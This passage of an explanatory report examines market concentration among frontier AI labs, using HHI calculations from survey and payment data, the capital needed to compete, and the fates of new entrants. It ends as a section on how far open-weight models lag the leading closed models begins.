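# Will open-weight models, specialist companies or acquisitions reduce concentration among frontier AI providers?

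## What is frontier model concentration and how is it measured?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It can write software, draft documents and analyse data, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. The companies that develop and sell these models are called frontier labs, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Frontier model concentration is the degree to which a few of these labs hold most of the market, by a stated measure such as customer spending.

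Economists care about frontier model concentration because the gains they expect from AI depend on firms everywhere being able to get good models cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, argues that this requires markets that stay open to new entrants and let users switch at low cost.

### Closed models, open-weight models and how companies sell them

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Astra, keeps this file private, and customers send their text to the developer's or a partner's computers to get an answer. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, posts the file for download under a licence that may carry conditions. Anyone with the hardware can then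 run the model, alter it or charge others for using it. This affects market power because several hosting companies can compete on price to serve the same open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it and on what terms.

AI labs earn money in several ways. They sell subscriptions to chat assistants and similar products for a fixed monthly price per person. Software developers more often buy through an API, which lets their own programs send work to a model, and pay by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payments for American businesses, recently put the average price its customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic at $0.56 per million tokens. The labs also sell finished applications, especially coding agents, which use tokens at each of the many steps in a programming task. The big cloud companies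 also resell the labs' models. This complicates almost every attempt to measure the market, because when a bank buys Anthropic's models on its Amazon bill, for example, the purchase doesn't show up as a payment to Anthropic.

Three developments could reduce concentration among frontier AI providers. Open-weight models, which lag the leaders' closed models by some months, might take customers from the leaders or force them to cut prices. Vertical specialists, companies that sell AI for one task or industry, might deal with customers directly and switch between underlying models. A large company might also buy a small lab and fund it as a serious rival, though an acquisition can just as easily remove a rival. Any of these might reduce concentration by one measure but not another, because having the best model, collecting the revenue and setting the price are separate things. For example, an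 open-weight model that earns almost nothing may still limit what Anthropic can charge.

### The three-firm share and the HHI

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined market share of the three largest sellers. It is easy to read, but it doesn't show how evenly those sellers divide the market. The total is about 95% whether three firms have about 32% each or one firm has 93% and the other two have 1% each.

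Competition authorities therefore prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It squares each firm's percentage share before adding, so that a large firm counts for more than several small ones of the same combined size:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The index runs from near zero, in a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, in a market with a single seller. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which has a score of 2,600. A market of four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% would have a score of 5,200.

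The most widely quoted shares for frontier models come from Menlo Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) divides business spending on model APIs as follows. The squares and totals are calculated from its figures.

| | Share 2025 | Squared | Share 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 | 55% | 3,025 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 | 31% | 961 |
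| Google | 21% | 441 | 9% | 81 |
| Three firms together | 88% | 2,770 | 95% | 4,067 |

The missing firms have little effect on the index. Their combined share was 12% in 2025, which could add at most 144 points if one company held all of it, and 5% in 2026, which could add at most 25. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, which fell from about 3.6 to about 2.5. Nearly all of the rise in the index comes from Anthropic, whose gain in share added 1,425 points, while Google's loss of share subtracted 360.

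The US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800 (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). Five firms with equal shares would produce an HHI of 2,000, which is above that threshold, while six would produce 1,667. The guidelines were issued in 2023, under the Biden administration, and are still in force. The two federal antitrust agencies jointly decided to keep them, according to The Global Legal Post, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in an FTC announcement that they remain the framework for its merger reviews. *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026) reports that the commission uses them for AI deals in particular.

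On Menlo's figures, the HHI for enterprise API spending was well above the threshold in 2025 and is now more than twice the threshold. This is not unlawful in itself, because the agencies use the threshold to screen mergers. If a merger in a market above the threshold also raises the index by more than 100 points, they presume it harms competition unless the companies can rebut this. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares, so Anthropic, at 55%, would exceed the 100-point limit by buying a competitor with 1% of the market (2 × 55 × 1 = 110). The HHI is weaker evidence outside merger review. A ProMarket explainer (2024) treats concentration as an indicator of potential harm, and whether the harm occurs depends on how the firms behave and who could enter the market.

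### What Menlo's figures rest on

An index computed to four digits looks more exact than it is, because the market shares behind it come from surveys and modelled estimates. Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for Menlo Ventures between 8 and 26 September 2026, according to 岳 (2026) in a Chinese business daily article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Menlo's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), which supplies the base-year figures, drew on a separate survey of about 500 American decision-makers and a bottom-up market model. The 2026 edition also combines survey answers with modelled estimates, and its totals are annualised run rates. The headline $176.8 billion is therefore September's rate of spending projected over a year, as THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) explains.

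Sample size is one concern, since 400 answers to a yes-or-no question leave a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Estimates of spending shares are less certain, because a few heavy spenders can outweigh everyone else. Menlo's respondents seem to include such spenders, as their average spending reached 4.7 times the previous year's level while the median reached only 2.2 times.

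The other worry is that Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in publishing figures in which Anthropic leads. Menlo discloses this stake. It has also invested in OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the models they choose and supplies some of the report's usage data.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models, while Menlo's figure at the time was 27% of API spending. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes, so each firm's survey ranks a company it has invested in first. Bias may explain some of the gap, but the surveys also differ in scope. a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, who may buy differently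 from Menlo's respondents, and it asked about all model spending, while Menlo's figure covers only APIs.

The two surveys nearly agree on concentration, though. The executives a16z surveyed expected 53% of their 2026 spending to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, which gives a three-firm share of 89% and an index of at least 3,457. Menlo's figures would still show high concentration if they overstated Anthropic's share by 15 points and understated OpenAI's by the same amount. OpenAI would then lead with 46%, followed by Anthropic with 40% and Google with 9%, and the index would be about 3,800. The index would fall below 1,800 only if Menlo had greatly understated the small sellers' shares. The evidence that the market is highly concentrated is therefore stronger than the evidence about which company leads, at least for American businesses buying from the labs.

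### Counting customers instead of dollars

Payment records don't depend on what executives remember or choose to report. The Ramp AI Index draws on card and bill payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp counts a business as an adopter once it has a transaction with an AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026.

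Those two figures add up to 85.4%, yet only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, because a business that pays both labs is counted twice. The difference means that at least 28.6% of all the businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is at least half of those that pay for AI. Adoption rates like these are not market shares because they do not sum to 100%, and squaring them to get an HHI would be meaningless.

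Counts of adopters also give a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm with a thousand coding agents. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median business spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with a median of about $10,200 in the top 1%. Anthropic's four-point lead among adopters could therefore mean a large lead in revenue or none.

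*69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) describes gaps in Ramp's data as well. Large enterprises often negotiate contracts or buy through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many use other companies to manage their spending. The data also omits free tools and employees' personal accounts. These gaps probably partly explain why Google has only 1.3% of token volume in Ramp's data but 9% of API spending in Menlo's.

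Surveys that ask about use rather than payment put still other companies first. In VentureBeat's August 2026 poll, which Marshall reports, 162 enterprises named their main platform for running AI agents, and 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Both the leader and the sample had changed in every wave since the spring. A month later, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found 68% of enterprises using Google Cloud or Gemini in production and 41% using OpenAI. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which polled 3,003 American business decision-makers in July, found Microsoft's Copilot the most widely adopted. Copilot, which Microsoft sells alongside its office software, shows that the company a worker deals with need not be the one that built the model.

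### Which market?

The choice of denominator affects estimates of AI market share more than any sampling error does. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, by Dubach, compares four well-known estimates of the enterprise AI market in 2025, which range fortyfold, from Menlo's $37 billion to $1,478 billion from the research firm Gartner. Menlo's estimate covers American spending on generative AI, while Gartner's covers worldwide spending on all kinds of AI. Menlo's 2026 edition, which separates the use of AI from the cost of developing models, gives $33 billion for 2025.

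The three labs receive 69% of everything businesses spend on using AI, including applications and infrastructure, compared with 95% of API spending. Their share of this wider market was 50% a year earlier, so it is rising, as it is in the API market. Menlo's summary does not split the 69% by lab. If the labs divide it in the same proportions as their API revenue, their part of the index comes to about 2,150, up from roughly 900 in 2025, which is half the API figure but rising faster. An equal split would give under 1,600 before counting other companies, so whether the wider market passes the 1,800 line depends on how the labs' share is split and how much other companies add. The labs' combined revenue in this market rose from roughly $16.5 billion to $122.7 billion a year. Their own coding agents, which grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, account for only about a fifth of that growth.

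Consumers are a separate market. Menlo's mid-2025 estimate of the API market excluded revenue from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, and from Anthropic's workplace and coding products. ChatGPT reached a hundred million users within two months of its release in 2022, so any measure that included consumers would probably raise OpenAI's share and lower Anthropic's.

Geography matters as much, and Menlo surveyed only Americans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their models in mainland China, where domestic companies serve the demand, so the three American labs would have a lower share of a world market that included China. That market might still be concentrated by country, because the OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China.

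Measuring market share in tokens instead of dollars favours providers with low prices. Open-weight models account for 19% of enterprise use on Menlo's figures but only 4% of the spending. The right measure depends on the purpose, since spending shows which providers earn the money to train the next model and tokens show whose models are used.

### New leaders, high concentration

OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 34% by late 2024, while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%, according to Menlo Ventures figures quoted by Willison (2024). By the middle of 2025, Anthropic led with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, Google with 20% and Meta with 9%, according to a survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures (2025).

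Concentration fell slightly during that slide. OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for 2,644 points at the end of 2023, and the five shares that Menlo gave for mid-2025 give an index of 2,131, which is still highly concentrated. These are shares of use, weighted by the scale of each customer's applications, so they are not directly comparable with the spending shares in the table above. In the spending series, the index then rose by almost half in a year, with a different company in the lead. The HHI doesn't depend on which company holds which share, so it would stay at 4,067 if Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged shares.

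The market leader may already be changing again. In the week of 7 September 2026, OpenRouter users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024, and a chart of Ramp data showed Astra overtaking Fable in the same month. Marshall reports both findings and notes that neither source covers the large enterprises that buy by contract.

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) examines why leaders in this market can lose their place so quickly. It compares generative AI with search engines and social networks, where three forces kept early winners on top for decades. Network effects, by which each new user makes a service more valuable to the others, are weak in generative AI because most people use a chatbot alone. Data feedback loops, in which users' behaviour improves the product and draws in more users, have so far helped the labs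 much less than they helped search engines. And because models cost money to run, the leaders do not give them away, so a newcomer can undercut them on price. Asoni and colleagues also find that businesses deliberately use several providers at once, which fits the overlap in Ramp's data. They acknowledge that the old forces could return once models draw on users' own data or sit inside larger platforms. They disclose that three of them have advised technology firms on antitrust matters, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI, and that Farronato sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

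### Contestability

Economists call a market contestable when the threat of entry or switching restrains prices, even if few firms sell in it. Contestability depends more on how hard it is for outsiders to enter and customers to leave than on the number of firms. The OECD names three conditions for it: limited gatekeeping, low switching costs and no conduct that shuts rivals out.

The OECD's evidence on models themselves is mostly encouraging. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. Two developers had models on that frontier three years ago and eight do now, and a place on it lasts only a few months.

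This definition of the frontier is looser than the one at the start of this section. A cheap model of middling quality is on the OECD's frontier if no equally good model costs less, so the eight developers on it may not all have a claim to the best model. This measure is better evidence about prices than about who leads in capability. Falling token prices may not mean smaller bills, because agents use far more tokens per task, as the OECD points out.

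Customers' behaviour only partly fits the theory. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 66% of those building on models had upgraded within their existing provider over the past year, 23% had changed nothing, and only 11% had switched vendor, although Menlo judged switching relatively easy. However, customers who already pay two labs, as at least half of Ramp's AI buyers do, can move work between them without switching vendor. The low switching rate therefore understates the pressure on the labs, though nobody has measured by how much.

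The OECD judges that technological leadership in models has been "repeatedly contested", but that the structural risks to competition are persistent and likely to grow. It still calls the market highly oligopolistic. Most of the risks it lists concern what a lab needs to build a model and how it reaches customers, rather than the models themselves. Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. A new lab has to buy its chips and computing power from these suppliers, one of which, Google, also sells its own frontier models. Firms that own several layers of the AI supply chain can favour their own models, bundle them with products that customers already use, or reserve the most capable ones for chosen partners.

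## How much capital does leadership take, and who can still enter?

A frontier lab needs compute, researchers and data, and compute costs the most. Outsiders could only estimate these costs until 2026, when OpenAI's audited accounts leaked and Anthropic disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law required before it could sell shares to the public.

### One training run is a small part of the bill

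The quoted cost of a model usually covers only its final training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce the released weights. Most of a lab's research computing happens earlier, as researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that never reach customers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on final runs for released models.

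MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese labs, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Total research compute therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. The estimates are rough because Denain and Wu had to convert each run's computation into dollars using assumed rental prices and chip efficiency. MiniMax's share would also drop to about 12% without one family of video models.

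Final training runs can shrink while total spending on research compute grows, so their size alone can give the false impression that leadership is getting cheaper. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, yet its research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending shows the other costs. Of about $9.7 billion, $4.1 billion went on research compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures come from press reports of Anthropic's own projections from December 2025, but the projected revenue of $4.5 billion was close to the $4.6 billion the company later reported in a filing.

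Staff are expensive because few people know how to build frontier models. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Data is harder to price. Text from the public web costs little to collect, but labelled examples for a particular task cost more, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) note in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Labs that generate artificial data instead shift part of their data costs to compute.

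### What the leaders spend and owe

The table gives OpenAI's costs in billions of dollars. The 2024 figures come from Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which published the leaked accounts, and the 2025 figures come from Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. The last cost line for 2025 is the total minus the other cost lines.

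| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the models) | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Other | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Total costs | 12.5 | 34.0 |

OpenAI spent more on research and development alone than it earned in either year. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft, mostly for rented computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in total that year, half of all its spending.

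Headline losses are a poor guide to what leadership costs. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, but only $8 billion without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Asianet Newsable. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in the same year, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The charge arises because Anthropic borrowed through notes that convert into its shares. When its valuation rises, the notes become more valuable and accountants record the increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

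Spending is the better measure, and OpenAI's is still rising. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it spent about $21 billion that quarter. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The company has put off its own listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

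Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs from revenue. It spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh's newsletter analysis of the filing, *AI* (2026). In that quarter, it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose to about $17 billion, but compute cost $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The investment research site Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

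According to the filing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. A rival could not expect to reach the same position for $10 billion, because Anthropic's customers paid for most of its computing in 2026 and a newcomer has no customers.

Anthropic's compute spending still allows a rough estimate of the cost of matching its research. It is spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year. In 2025, 60% of its compute spending went to research and the rest to serving customers. If the split were the same today, research compute would cost about $24 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because serving customers takes a larger share as sales grow, but it would still be several times what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

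The larger sums are still to be paid. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven compute contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Parekh puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at about $800 billion, as does Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. More than a third of that is for a competitor's technology, with about $161 billion for systems built on Google's own AI chips and $115 billion for Google's cloud. To help pay for these commitments, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

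Google's costs are harder to isolate because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish separate accounts for the Gemini models and uses the same data centres for search, YouTube and cloud customers' software. Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Its net profit was about $132 billion in 2025, so it could pay for its models without raising money from investors.

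### Why high fixed costs favour few firms

Vipra and Korinek set out the standard argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. A lab has to pay for training before it sells anything, and it pays the same amount whether it then serves a thousand customers or a billion. That is a fixed cost. Each additional answer costs little to produce, which is a low variable cost. The average cost of a unit is then

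$$\text{average cost} = \frac{F}{q} + c$$

where F is the fixed cost, q the number of units sold and c the variable cost of each. The first term shrinks as sales grow, so the largest seller has the lowest costs, and an entrant has to reach a similar size before it can match the leader's price.

The effect is stronger because the models are general. The same model can plan a holiday or check computer code, so a lab can spread one fixed cost over many industries. Vipra and Korinek add that early leaders secure scarce chips and researchers before latecomers can. They conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because more engineers can build such models and the compute costs less. They did not think the costs of 2023 would keep rivals out for long, but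 expected larger models to create a serious barrier.

OpenAI's accounts fit the first half of this argument. Research and development cost it $2.11 per dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.47 in 2025, even though the research budget more than doubled. A competitor with the same budget and half the revenue in 2025 would have spent $2.93 per dollar of revenue.

Company accounts suggest that variable costs are higher than the 2023 paper assumed. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar of sales in 2025, and Anthropic spent about 60 cents per dollar on running its models. Ordinary software companies spend far less to serve a customer. High variable costs make size less of an advantage, because a large lab pays for the computing behind each answer just as a small one does. Economies of scale are therefore real but weaker than the paper assumed.

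Korinek and Vipra's later version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Economic Policy, 2025), is more cautious. It describes fierce competition among the leading labs and treats further concentration, including the market tipping to a single firm, as a future risk. The market has not tipped so far, since three labs still share most of the spending and the lead has changed hands.

Fixed costs alone don't seem to explain why there are so few firms, though. If they were the only limit, a market that grows sevenfold in a year, as the three labs' enterprise revenue did, should have room for many more firms.

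### Sutton's theory: when a bigger market means bigger budgets

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries stay concentrated however large they become. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology largely determines this cost. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and a larger plant would not make better salt. In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research to make customers prefer their products. Sutton called these costs endogenous because competition determines them. He compared food and drink industries in six countries and found that large markets were often fragmented where firms advertised little, but stayed concentrated where they advertised heavily.

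A toy model shows the difference. Suppose that customers spend a total of S and that N identical firms compete for it. Each has revenue of S/N. In a textbook model where firms choose how much to sell, each keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue as profit before fixed costs, because more competitors mean lower prices. Profit before fixed costs is therefore S/N². New firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost F:

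$$\frac{S}{N^2} = F \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

| Market size S | Fixed cost F | Firms N | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 16 | 5 | 2,000 |

A market of 100 with a fixed cost of 4 supports five firms. If the market grows to 400 and the fixed cost stays at 4, it supports ten, and the HHI falls well below the 1,800 threshold. If the fixed cost also rises to 16, the market again supports only five.

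Competition over quality pushes the fixed cost up. Suppose ten firms each spend 4 in the market of 400. One of them spends more, builds a clearly better product and takes customers from the other nine. The reward is four times what it was when the market was 100, which justifies a much larger budget. Competitors then have to match the spending or leave. The fourfold increase in the toy model is only an illustration, since Sutton's theory gives a minimum level of concentration that market growth cannot remove, rather than an exact number of firms.

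The theory applies to AI only if spending buys quality that customers will pay for. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI judges compute to be the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, so the link between money and quality looks strong. The theory also requires the spending to be sunk, but only part of AI spending is sunk. A lab can't recover what it spent on salaries and failed experiments, but a company that owns a data centre can rent it out, which makes entry less risky for firms that build their own data centres.

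Recent figures give the theory mixed support. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs were only four times as high. In the toy model's terms, S grew much faster than F, which should make room for more firms. But labs can win customers faster than anyone can build data centres, so spending may lag behind revenue. OpenAI's tripled compute budget and Anthropic's $800 billion of commitments look like a delayed form of the escalation that Sutton describes.

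### Five companies that tried

Meta offers the best evidence that a determined company can still reach the frontier. It released Muse Wonder in October 2026, a little over a year after Mark Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work around what he called personal superintelligence. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the model trailed only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and matched OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Meta does not publish the model's cost, but its total capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, funded by advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

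Meta now has a top model, but this has not yet visibly changed which providers get the revenue. Patience (2026), in the analyst newsletter *Edition 15*, points out that Meta has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder. Three days after releasing it, Meta also gave away the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which Patience expects to be good enough for many potential buyers. Menlo's survey predates both releases, so it cannot show whether Muse Wonder has won any business.

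xAI got to the front without a profitable parent. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and it raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $20 billion in January 2026. In mid-2025 Bloomberg reported that it was spending about $1 billion a month. Most of the money came from outside investors, though Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla, also agreed to contribute. Its Grok 4 model led several reasoning benchmarks for a short time in July 2025. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, which would mean that xAI paid more than its competitors for the same capability.

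xAI's business customers never came in large numbers, and in February 2026 it merged into SpaceX. SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI reports. Anthropic's contract is reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, an article on a share-trading site. That would be $15 billion a year. Data centres built to challenge the leading labs now earn money by helping two of them.

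Amazon had more money than either but has come less close to the frontier. It launched its own Nova models in December 2024 and has sold them largely on low price and speed. It spent about $130 billion on capital projects in 2025, although much of that went on warehouses and cloud services for other companies. In October 2026 Patience named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and now Meta as the companies at the frontier, but not Amazon. Amazon also had the sales channel that Meta lacks, because businesses already buy models through its cloud. They often buy models from Anthropic, a company in which Amazon holds a large stake.

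Reflection and Mistral are specialised AI companies with no other source of income. Reflection, an American start-up, raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round led by Nvidia. That would pay for less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Mistral, a French lab, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from the chip-equipment maker ASML. In October 2026 Reflection announced Beam, its first model, and Mistral announced Mistral Large 4. Lambert describes both as competing with Chinese open-weight models that were already months old. Meta released the weights of a stronger model before either company had released its own.

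It is too early to say whether Reflection will attract customers, because Beam is so new. Mistral has sold models since 2023 and has customers, especially in Europe, where some governments and companies prefer a local supplier. Its share of the American enterprise market is small. By Menlo's figures, xAI, Amazon and Mistral together had at most 5% of API spending.

### Does a new entrant need another business?

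Profits from another business seem almost necessary for a new entrant today, but they are not enough. Meta and Amazon both had them, and only Meta reached the frontier. xAI reached it on investors' money and then merged into a company with a rocket and satellite business. Reflection and Mistral raised sums that would have been large in 2023 and remain well behind. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and xAI's famous founder was able to raise enough from outside investors as recently as last year.

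Anthropic and OpenAI also began without another business to fund them. But they started when a leading model cost far less to build, and they increased their spending after each previous model had attracted customers or investors. Vipra and Korinek quote an estimate that GPT-4 cost somewhat over $100 million to train. A newcomer now has to raise tens of billions of dollars before it sells anything.

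The obstacle is mainly finance, because chips and data centres are available to those who can pay. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX's deals show that even a competitor will rent out capacity. But lenders want to know who will pay for that capacity. In October 2026 the yields on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, rose above 15%, and the data-centre company Firmus abandoned its listing. Lenders continued to finance projects where a creditworthy customer had already signed a contract, as Patience reports. A start-up without revenue usually can't be that customer, unlike Meta, Amazon or an established lab.

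### The case that scale is no protection

By contrast, Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that large training budgets give no lasting advantage. Capability that was once exclusive soon becomes cheap, and much of what users value now comes from cheaper work done after the main training stage. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run. Grogan also thinks the way labs raise money has inflated their costs. When a cloud company invests in a lab and the lab spends the money on that company's computers, neither has much reason to economise.

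Grogan's best-known example is DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests and reportedly cost under $6 million to train. He compares this with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, and concludes that R1 cost about a thousandth as much.

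The $6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, and covers only the chip time used for training. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek later put the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000, which again excludes the cost of finding out which training run would work.

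If DeepSeek's final training run used the same share of its research compute as final runs did at the three labs Denain and Wu studied, its research compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost far more, about $1.6 billion, although DeepSeek has not confirmed this figure and used the servers for more than one model. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, covered these costs, so DeepSeek too relied on profits from another business.

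The comparison with Amodei's forecast also sets the cost of R1, which matched the o1 model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, against the cost of models that did not yet exist. Epoch AI compares R1 with o1 and estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation, although its figure for o1 is partly a guess. A tenfold saving is a considerable achievement and would worry any lab that planned to keep earning money from an old model, but it is far less than a thousandfold saving.

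A tenfold saving helps followers less if the leaders can use it too. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. Leaders and followers learn new methods from each other, and the leaders can run more experiments to find them. Training on the outputs of stronger models helps followers more than leaders, and might let them use several times less compute. Epoch AI doubts that this closes the whole gap, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a breakthrough could change this conclusion.

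Grogan is right that a fixed level of capability doesn't stay valuable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models which run on a personal computer match the frontier in less than a year, and concluded that leaders have to keep improving or offer something besides the model. But under Sutton's theory, a lab has to pay for each new lead because the last one was temporary, so the barrier to entry is the annual budget rather than the cost of any single model.

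The two views differ on whether customers will keep paying for the newest model. If last year's capability is enough for most work, extra spending on quality wins few customers, and the market can support more firms as it grows. Spending in 2026 mostly supports Sutton's view. The three leading labs' share of business spending on AI, including applications, has risen, contrary to Grogan's prediction in March that companies building applications would displace the labs. There was also some sign of price competition in the third quarter, as The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery to both aggressive price cuts and better models.

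## How far behind are open-weight models?

Most estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models. Much of the disagreement comes from what people test and when they make the comparison. The gap is one measure of how long a lab's lead lasts. If labs have to keep paying to replace leads that wear off, the value of each lead depends on how long it lasts.

### Months and points

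The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a score to when an open-weight model first matches it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two groups of models and the capability gap is the vertical distance.

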